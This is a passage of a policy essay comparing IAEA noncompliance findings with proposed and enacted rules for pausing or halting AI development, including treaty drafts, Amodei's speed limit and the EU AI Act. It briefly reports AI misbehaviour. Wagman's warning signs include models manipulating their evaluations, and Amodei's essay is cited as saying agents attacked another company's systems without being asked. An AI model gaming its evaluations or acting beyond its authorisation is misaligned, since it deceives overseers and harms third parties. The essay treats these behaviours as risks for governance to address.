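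Jenkins sees the same difficulty. The phrase could mean that a state has blocked verification, or only that inspectors lack enough grounds to say that no diversion took place. On the second reading, a state could be in trouble without having done anything wrong. Something like this happened in 1981, when the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan was staying in civil use. Pakistan had started to make its own fuel outside safeguards after Canada stopped supplying it, and India had a similar problem. The Director General said he was not reporting a breach, and both governments later accepted extra safeguards. Their agreements were of an older type without paragraph 19, but the episode shows that the agency can be unable to verify a state's compliance even when the state has done nothing wrong.

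The Board can use both grounds at once, as it did in its 1993 case against North Korea. The full title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists both the state's noncompliance and the agency's "Inability to Verify the Non-diversion" of material.

### The cases

The Board has made seven findings against six states, and in two further cases it considered serious reporting failures and made no finding.

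| State | Board's decision | Votes for, against and abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Noncompliance, July 1991 | 31–1–3 | Inspectors dismantled the programme under a Security Council order from April 1991; the last weapons-related sanctions ended in 2010 |
| Romania | Noncompliance, June 1992 | No vote | The Board told the Security Council "for information purposes"; the new government had already put the matter right |
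| North Korea | Noncompliance, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, after which the Security Council imposed sanctions |
| Libya | Noncompliance, March 2004 | No vote | The Board told the Security Council for information only; Libya gave up its programme, and the Board closed the case in 2008 |
| South Korea | No finding, November 2004 | No vote | The agency concluded for 2007 that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use |
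| Egypt | No finding, 2005 | No vote | The agency declared the reported issues "no longer outstanding" in its statement for 2008 |
| Iran | Noncompliance, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | The Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2006; sanctions followed in December |
| Syria | Noncompliance, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | The Board reported it to the Security Council, which took no action |
| Iran | Noncompliance, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | The Board reported it to the Security Council in September 2026 |

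Iraq, Romania and Libya all returned to compliance, but the Board's finding had little to do with it. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had ordered it to disarm three months before the Board voted. Romania's breach took place under the Ceaușescu regime, and the new government asked the inspectors to come. Libya had already announced that it would abandon its weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States that the IAEA had not been officially told about. The governments of North Korea, Iran and Syria did not want to comply when the Board found against them, and none of them gave way because of it. The Board found Syria in noncompliance almost four years after Israel had bombed its undeclared reactor.

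Findlay takes the falling number of yes votes between 1991 and 2011 as evidence that the Board has become more political. That may be so, but the cases also became harder. By July 1991 inspectors had seen much of Iraq's hidden programme, whereas the Syrian case rested on a building that no longer existed. The decline also does not appear to be steady, since 23 Board members voted to report Iran in September 2026.

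### Two breaches without a finding

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier, work that nobody had declared. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion and plutonium experiments in the 1980s. Safeguards staff discovered Egypt's failures through scientific publications that described materials and activities missing from its declarations, some of them 40 years old. ElBaradei called the South Korean failures a matter of "serious concern" and the Egyptian ones a matter of "concern". The Board agreed with him both times through a summary by its chair and adopted no resolution.

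The amounts in South Korea's case were tiny, but so was the amount in Romania's, about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department in 2004, argued in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea had plainly been in noncompliance and that the Board had set "an unfortunate precedent", partly for political reasons. He pointed out that South Korea had refused the agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

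Other writers find the decisions easier to defend. Carlson attributes both states' failures to problems such as misunderstanding, poor training and weak regulators, and says that the Board can decline to find noncompliance if all the facts convince it that no diversion took place. Jenkins stresses that the South Korean government said it had not known of the experiments, that they had stopped, and that nothing pointed to an official interest in weapons. Later events support that view. He concedes, though, that a formal finding would have helped the system by setting a low threshold for future cases.

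Politics undoubtedly played some part. South Korea lobbied in Washington against a report to the Security Council because it did not want to appear alongside North Korea and Iran. The American ambassador told the Board that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting, while his government was pressing for a report on Iran. Romania had no such interest in avoiding a report because, by ElBaradei's account, its new leaders wanted to discredit the old ones.

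The Board's decisions look reasonable when judged by the danger each case posed. They are much harder to justify from the text of Article XII.C, which makes no exception for breaches by friendly or careless states. The Board doesn't publish its reasons, as Jenkins acknowledges, so outsiders cannot tell how much South Korea's alliance with the United States mattered. WHO's emergency committees drew a similar complaint, although they at least issue statements explaining their decisions.

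### Iran's first finding, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, and Iran admitted that the facility there was a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the machines that do this can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for bombs.

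Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach. Iran argued that it had to notify the agency of a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Other states with comparable arrangements had accepted a stricter rule requiring notice as soon as they planned a facility, but Iran had not. Its failure to declare imported uranium was a much clearer breach. ElBaradei listed several such failures in his first written report in June 2003, and in November he reported that Iran had concealed many of its activities and breached its agreement.

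The Board still made no finding, because Britain, France and Germany had struck a deal in October 2003 under which Iran would suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol while talks continued. The United States objected strongly. When that deal broke down, the three countries negotiated another in November 2004 and promised not to support reporting Iran to the Security Council while the suspension lasted.

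That arrangement collapsed in the summer of 2005, when a new Iranian government restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. On 24 September, three years and a month after the first public disclosure, the Board found Iran in noncompliance. It postponed referring the case to the Security Council because China and Russia were opposed. After Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz, the Board reported it to the Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions. The Council imposed sanctions that December.

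A commission on non-proliferation complained in 2009 that the delay had put the agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins replies that it lasted less than two years, counting from November 2003, and that most Board members chose it to give diplomacy a chance. His defence has some merit, because the pause held back at least part of Iran's enrichment work and gave inspectors wider access for a time. But his defence also confirms that the timing of the finding depended mainly on the state of the negotiations, since the Board had known of serious breaches and concealment for almost two years.

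The finding did not end the enrichment either. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol as soon as the Board reported the country to the Security Council. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most provisions of the resolutions the Security Council adopted between 2006 and 2010. Iran accepted temporary limits on its programme in an interim deal in November 2013. In July 2015, it accepted broader limits in an agreement with six powers that lifted most of the sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits step by step.

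### Iran's second finding and the war, 2025–2026

The second finding concerned the uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been asking about since 2019. Most of the suspected work dated from the early 2000s or before. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to noncompliance. It did not report Iran to the Security Council at that point. Iran condemned the vote and announced a new enrichment site.

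Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. The vote can hardly have caused an operation of that size overnight, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations seven months earlier, in November 2024. But the vote may have made the attack easier to justify, and Israel may have timed it with the vote in mind.

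UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025. Here too, the Board's noncompliance finding came first but was not the legal cause. The sanctions returned under a "snapback" clause in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement. Any remaining party to the agreement could complain that another was seriously failing to perform it, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August. They did not need a noncompliance finding to do so, and the Board had not yet sent its finding to the Council, but IAEA reports on Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium supplied much of the evidence. Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions are legally back in force.

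The agency did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. Doing so required a separate resolution, which Russia, China and Niger opposed, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By then a second dispute had become more pressing than the one about old uranium traces. In June 2026 the Board had called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, and Iran had not done so. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told a Security Council meeting that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

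In November 2026 inspectors still could not enter any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but the IAEA had not verified Iran's stock for almost a year and a half. Inspectors also did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report described in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). They had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

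Iran and the Western governments disagree about who is to blame for this. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It had reason to take the threats seriously, since the United States and Israel had attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and cite Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

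Under the standard safeguards agreement, Carlson notes, a state may sometimes have good reason to keep inspectors away from a site for a limited time, such as a major safety problem, but it must then promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job. An attack on the site seems at least as good a reason. It would excuse a delay, but probably not a refusal to discuss alternatives. The agency has invited Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". Iran says it remains committed to its safeguards obligations and will resume them fully when conditions permit.

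### What a finding can and cannot do

The Board has little power to punish states. In June 1994 it suspended most of the agency's technical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and it may ignore a report. After the Board reported North Korea in April 1993, the Council merely "called upon" it to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. The Council imposed sanctions 13 years later, in response to a nuclear test that seismologists could detect.

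A finding gives governments an official basis for acting together. They can build support for sanctions much more easily with a decision by an international body than with one country's intelligence, which is presumably why the United States worked hard to get a finding against Iran in 2003. But a finding is neither sufficient for sanctions, as Syria's case shows, nor necessary. The Council acted against Iraq before the Board did, and the 2025 snapback bypassed the Board.

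Accusing a state can also lead it to restrict the access the agency needs to gather evidence. ElBaradei worried in 2003 that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT if the Board pressed it too hard. Iran stayed, and although it dropped the Additional Protocol in 2006, it remained one of the most heavily inspected countries in the world. The agency lost much more access after the bombing in 2025, so that loss can't be attributed to the finding alone.

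The threat of a noncompliance finding may achieve more than the finding. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, the Egyptian ambassador sent ElBaradei an angry letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei told him that unless he withdrew it, a detailed account of Egypt's own failings would go to the Board. A conciliatory letter arrived within days, although the agency had still not identified the source of the particles when it published its statement for 2008. Disputes that end this way never appear in a list of noncompliance cases, so the list overrepresents governments that were unwilling to back down and probably makes the system look less effective than it is.

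## Which kind of finding do current AI proposals and laws rely on?

No international agency has powers over AI like those the IAEA has over nuclear material. But researchers and company executives have drafted rules for stopping dangerous development, and the European Union has put some into law. Most of these texts rely on findings of both hazard and violation. Proposals to halt models for being dangerous usually start with a count of computing operations. The strictest treaty draft relies mainly on violations but also lets officials pause a training run that broke no rule.

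### Stopping a model because it is dangerous

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends its own treaty, which would set a compute threshold. Developers could lawfully cross the threshold, since it serves only as an "initial filter" for models that need closer examination. AI security institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and decide whether it poses an "unacceptable risk" through loss of control, some other malfunction or deliberate misuse. If they decide it does, the states in the treaty should make sure that its development pauses. The developer need not have broken any rule, so the institutes could act on the honest test results in the opening example.

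However, the proposal gives the institutes two different standards. They "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the pause follows only if they "determine" that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the tests are inconclusive, the first standard would support a pause and the second would not. The institutes may ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level, but the proposal does not specify that level.

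*International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. The UK's institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so if developers had to prove safety by testing alone, the institutes might have to pause nearly every model above the threshold.

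It also matters which institute makes the judgement. The deepest tests require security clearances and access to a company's secrets, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. American officials would then judge American companies, and other governments would have to accept the results. By contrast, the WHO's Director-General does not work for the government of the country with the outbreak.

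*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that frontier AI developers coordinate pauses, using tests for dangerous capabilities to help decide whether work on a model could continue. The 2025 treaty keeps the tests but has public institutes judge the results and states enforce their judgement.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, would intervene before anyone finds an unacceptable risk. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs in advance. Her examples are:

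- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- development methods that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

If the signs show safeguards falling behind as a dangerous capability comes closer, Wagman would have developers slow down or suspend steps named in the agreement before they reach that capability. The last two signs concern developers' conduct, but neither has to be a violation. For example, buying a large number of chips could be legal and still count as a warning.

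This is a hazard finding about a danger that has not yet arrived. It would let governments act at a stage when the COVID-19 committee, in January 2020, had no option short of a full emergency. But two rivals would have to turn words such as "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" into numbers before either could rely on them. Wagman does not expect the United States and China to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, but she thinks they could agree on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants. She also thinks each would hold back only if it were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

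### How a compute threshold turns a hazard into a rule

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on findings of violation. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it forbids every party to develop it. Inspectors could hardly enforce that ban by itself, because a test that proved a system had this ability would come too late. The draft therefore also prohibits an earlier step that inspectors can measure.

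Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they note that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They limit the number of computing operations as a stand-in, with the threshold set below the level at which they expect danger. They therefore judge the hazard once, for every developer, and turn that judgment into a rule that a party can break. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The two countries could still dispute the size of an explosion, but they did not have to argue about whether a particular bomb was too destructive.

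The draft has several limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report the code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body authorises an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

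The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as many to train, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by the middle of that year. The draft would prevent large modifications to those models but would not stop people from using them, since many are freely available.

A second rule would make the first easier to enforce by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone training a prohibited model quickly and in secret would therefore also have to hide a large number of chips, which would be a separate violation and perhaps easier to detect.

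The draft also presumes motive, stating that AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would apply even to a laboratory that secretly trained an oversized weather model. The IAEA similarly presumes at first that undeclared nuclear material may be part of a plan to divert it, but gives the state a chance to show otherwise. The article containing the AI presumption has no such provision, though a party accused of a breach can explain itself through the general dispute procedure, which gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer.

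Such a rule prohibits some harmless large models, so the technical body can make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. It also permits any dangerous model that a developer manages to train below the limit, which becomes easier as training methods improve. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes AI more capable and letting officials change the limits. The technical body may test models trained within the rules and use the results to revise the limits. If delay would endanger security, its Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. Evidence of a hazard in one developer's model would then lead to a stricter rule for everybody, without an accusation against that developer.

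The draft also contains a hazard trigger that does not require a breach. If monitoring of an approved training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This power is closer to a halt than anything the WHO can issue with a PHEIC, because the order is binding and could cover competitors who use the same methods. But the draft does not define "worrisome", and the order applies to training, not to finished models. If the developer in the opening example had trained its model within the limits, the technical body could stop the training of successors. The company could still run the model it had, although the research ban would probably forbid much of what it wanted the model to do.

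### Who would find the violation?

The Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding that it had committed a violation, and could also veto an order from the technical body. Inspectors would need the Council's agreement before making a special visit to a suspicious site. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures.

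These stronger measures, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is violating the treaty to build superintelligence, or is about to. It need not wait for the Council, which reviews the action after it has begun. Scher and colleagues call such measures a last resort and normally expect sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council to come first. They also argue that states would defend themselves whatever the treaty said, so it is better to write down the conditions. That may be right, but in the most serious cases one government's judgement could then replace the violation finding.

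The draft also allows a run to be stopped without any finding. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both countries' inspectors, and either can refuse. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American company's run without proving that the run was dangerous or that the company had done anything wrong. Requiring permission in advance makes a halt much easier to impose, but it also lets each rival obstruct the other's legitimate work.

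An earlier version of the text treated these questions differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. It gave the decisions to an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have had seats but no veto, and most decisions would have needed only a majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the developer could usually go ahead. Both versions had the same limits on computing and the same power to pause "worrisome" work. The later draft probably has a better chance of attracting the United States and China, but the earlier one would have allowed a finding against either of them.

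### Slowing down without a general pause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejects a general pause but supports several measures that could stop a particular model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked another company's systems without being asked to. His plan would place independent evaluators inside companies, coordinate companies in democratic countries, and then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He writes that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check, not halting the training of models.

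In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. These objections are to halting the whole field, and they do not rule out a government halting one project.

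His legislative proposals have become stronger over the year. In June he suggested that any model above a compute threshold should undergo an independent investigation before its public launch, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research in dangerous fields and loss of human control (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the government could block deployment. By November he wanted the government to be able to block frontier training and the use of models inside companies as well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage, which requires an "unacceptable risk to the public" and a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

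That would be a hazard finding by a national government, in almost the same words as the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes a related idea from the November essay, that the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Under that test, a capable model could go ahead if its safeguards were good enough. The company's framework also includes ordinary penalties for violations. According to Quartz (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish summaries, hire an independent evaluator and maintain strong security. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and increase with repeated breaches.

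The most unusual part of the November essay is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. This is a capability trigger, although it stops only one use of the model. It requires no finding that the model is dangerous or that its developer did wrong, but a company that ignored the wait would commit a violation.

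The speed limit fits the opening example well. The developer could finish its tests and perhaps even sell access to the model, but it could not immediately use the model to develop a successor. The limit also ends on a set date, whereas a halt based on an AI hazard otherwise has no simple ending. But unless the agency extends the period, the limit ends whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "significantly greater", and a company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

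Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, with a waiting period of 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values). Ortutay reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern led to the delay. Anthropic therefore stopped a training run without either kind of finding. Any company can do this, but a company that stops voluntarily can also start again whenever it likes.

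Critics consider these periods much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add 12 weeks. He thinks development has to stop and that slowing it slightly is not enough.

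Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is more favourable. The group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone them by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue during it. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that a halt's scope can matter more than its length.

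### A rule or a judgement?

Unlike Amodei, Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research to a rule that blocks capable models with inadequate safeguards. Like the rules Scher and colleagues use, the cap lets an inspector establish a breach by counting. The safeguards rule requires someone to judge how much safety is enough. Lifland believes that, with the present science of risk assessment, governments could not avoid contested decisions about individual models. He still supports giving them the power to block models under the safeguards rule, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

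He also thinks a slowdown in the United States would be too short without China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. He suggests two models for that deal: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and his own group's Plan A.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay begins with a political decision about the whole field and doesn't require a finding that a particular model is too dangerous or that a party has cheated. Such findings would presumably matter later, when governments had to decide whether someone was breaking the deal.

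AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies have caught up with the frontier. This openness would make it easier for outsiders to notice a dangerous capability, and secrecy itself would look suspicious. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that echoes nuclear deterrence and suggests that each side could destroy the other's computing hardware. If so, a rival government might decide whether to enforce the deal, much as it does for Protective Actions.

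### What European law already allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of trigger but uses them mainly to keep products off the market. Article 79 deals with AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. When a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product rules, has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. Under this procedure, a suspected hazard is enough to start the evaluation, but the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system only if it finds a violation. The company has at most 15 working days to do so. If it fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in that country.

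Article 82 covers the case that Article 79 leaves out, in which the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the act but still presents a risk. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and the European Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified. Legislators have thus accepted that a company can obey the rules and still be ordered to change its product. But whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is for, such as recruitment or use as a safety component in a machine. The ability to do AI research does not by itself make a general-purpose model high-risk, so Article 82 would probably not apply to the developer in the opening example.

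The act has separate provisions for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities associated with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that affects the whole EU market. The developer may present evidence against this classification, unlike the presumption in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Training a model above this threshold is lawful but brings extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks.

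Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel need not allege a breach. It cannot order anything itself, but the Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce that risk. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

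These requests have more force than the WHO's temporary recommendations. If a developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore finds a hazard first, and the developer commits a violation only if it then fails to comply. In practice, hazards and violations will often overlap, because a developer whose model poses a serious systemic risk may already have neglected its duty to reduce that risk.

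These provisions do not create a general power to halt training. The act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, and it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could keep the model in the opening example out of Europe, but the developer could probably keep using it in its own laboratories elsewhere to design a successor.

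Under the act's original timetable, all four articles apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models started a year earlier, but the Commission could not enforce them until the later date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 82 has little practical use until those requirements apply, because it covers systems that comply with them but are still dangerous.

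### The triggers compared

The table separates the different triggers within a proposal or law, because the same text can give different decisions to different bodies.

| Proposal or law | Finding required | Who decides | Who must stop, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | The model poses an unacceptable risk | AI security institutes | The model's developer pauses development, and its state enforces this |
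| Wagman's agreement | Agreed signs show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards | The United States and China agree on the signs in advance | Developers slow or pause specified steps |
| Scher and colleagues: training limits | A party broke the limits or lacked approval | The United States and China by consensus; a state may act alone on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | The party in breach and its developers |
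| Scher and colleagues: pause order | An approved run shows worrisome capabilities or behaviour | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | One training run or a whole class |
| Amodei: blocking power | The model poses an unacceptable risk to the public | A national government | The developer stops training, release or internal use |
| Amodei: speed limit | The model is significantly more capable; no finding of danger or fault | The law sets the period, and an agency can extend it | The developer does not use the model to improve later ones |
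| Plan A, AI Futures Project | None at the start; governments decide to delay superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments | Everyone developing superintelligence |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The system presents a risk and breaks the act | A national authority | The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | A national authority, with review by the Commission | The company removes the risk |
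| EU AI Act, Articles 90 and 93 | For risk-reducing measures, serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from scientists | The developer reduces the risk, or restricts or withdraws the model if asked |

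## Can an emergency declaration work when developers create the hazard and hold the evidence?

The WHO's model is harder to copy for AI because developers deliberately train their systems to be capable, whereas most outbreaks begin by accident, and because developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. There are still good reasons to try.

### The case for copying the WHO

The WHO can act on incomplete evidence, as it did over Ebola in May 2026. An AI body with the same power could act on worrying test results before anyone had been harmed, and without knowing the cause of the problem. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that states must report some health events before confirming the cause.

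Being able to declare an emergency without first finding a violator would help with AI, because it is often unclear whose system was responsible for an incident. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent AI incidents cannot be traced to a known developer. Several companies' systems might also cause harm by reacting to one another, even if each behaves acceptably by itself. A possible precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge within minutes. Experts still disagree about who or what was responsible. A body that needed a violator could not act in such a case until it had found one.

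A hazard declaration also covers lawful conduct, such as the developer's in the opening example, and it lets the developer's government cooperate without admitting a violation. China's government already plans for AI emergencies in similar terms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

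Finally, a declaration can cover every developer at once, so competitors with similar methods could not simply overtake the company that stopped.

### A capability benefits its owner

A government may hide an outbreak to protect trade and tourism, but it still wants the disease gone, and a declaration can bring money and expert help. A developer, by contrast, wants to keep its new capability. A model that does AI research could put the company well ahead of its competitors, and the government may value that lead as much as the company does. If officials fear, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, they would hesitate to tell an international body about a breakthrough at home.

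Commercial competition adds to the problem. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint when there is no verification and enforcement.

A defender of the WHO model can reply that companies have more reason to report a hazard when the halt applies to everybody. A company that would lose its lead by halting alone keeps it while the whole field is halted, and companies in second or third place gain a reason to report hazards at the leading company. Developers also have their own reasons to fear some dangers. For example, a company that has lost control of a model, or had one stolen, is a victim as well as a source of the hazard, and it may want help.

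This reply is convincing for thefts and accidents but weaker for a capability that works as its developer intended. The leading company would have to believe that the halt would stop its competitors too, including any secret projects abroad. It might also expect to extend its lead by continuing.

Warnings about such a capability may therefore have to come from someone else. The WHO can use unofficial reports, and an AI body could do the same. Employees may be the only people outside management who know about a capability while there is still time to act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, includes whistleblower protections.

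### The model stays with its developer

Scientists can divide a virus sample and send parts of it abroad, where any competent laboratory should get the same result. Governments sometimes refuse to share samples, as Indonesia did with H5N1 bird flu in 2007 during a dispute over access to vaccines. But a virus that spreads will eventually reach patients in other countries, whose doctors can take their own samples. An unreleased AI model may exist only on computers that its developer controls, so foreign scientists will not come across it by chance.

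Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers report about their own models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

One answer is to place independent evaluators inside the developer. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind, which Amodei proposed, and they are meant to have the same kind of access as employees. They could learn of a dangerous result at about the same time as the developer and repeat the test themselves. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company. An international body would probably need the right to send in its own evaluators, and the WHO has no comparable right.

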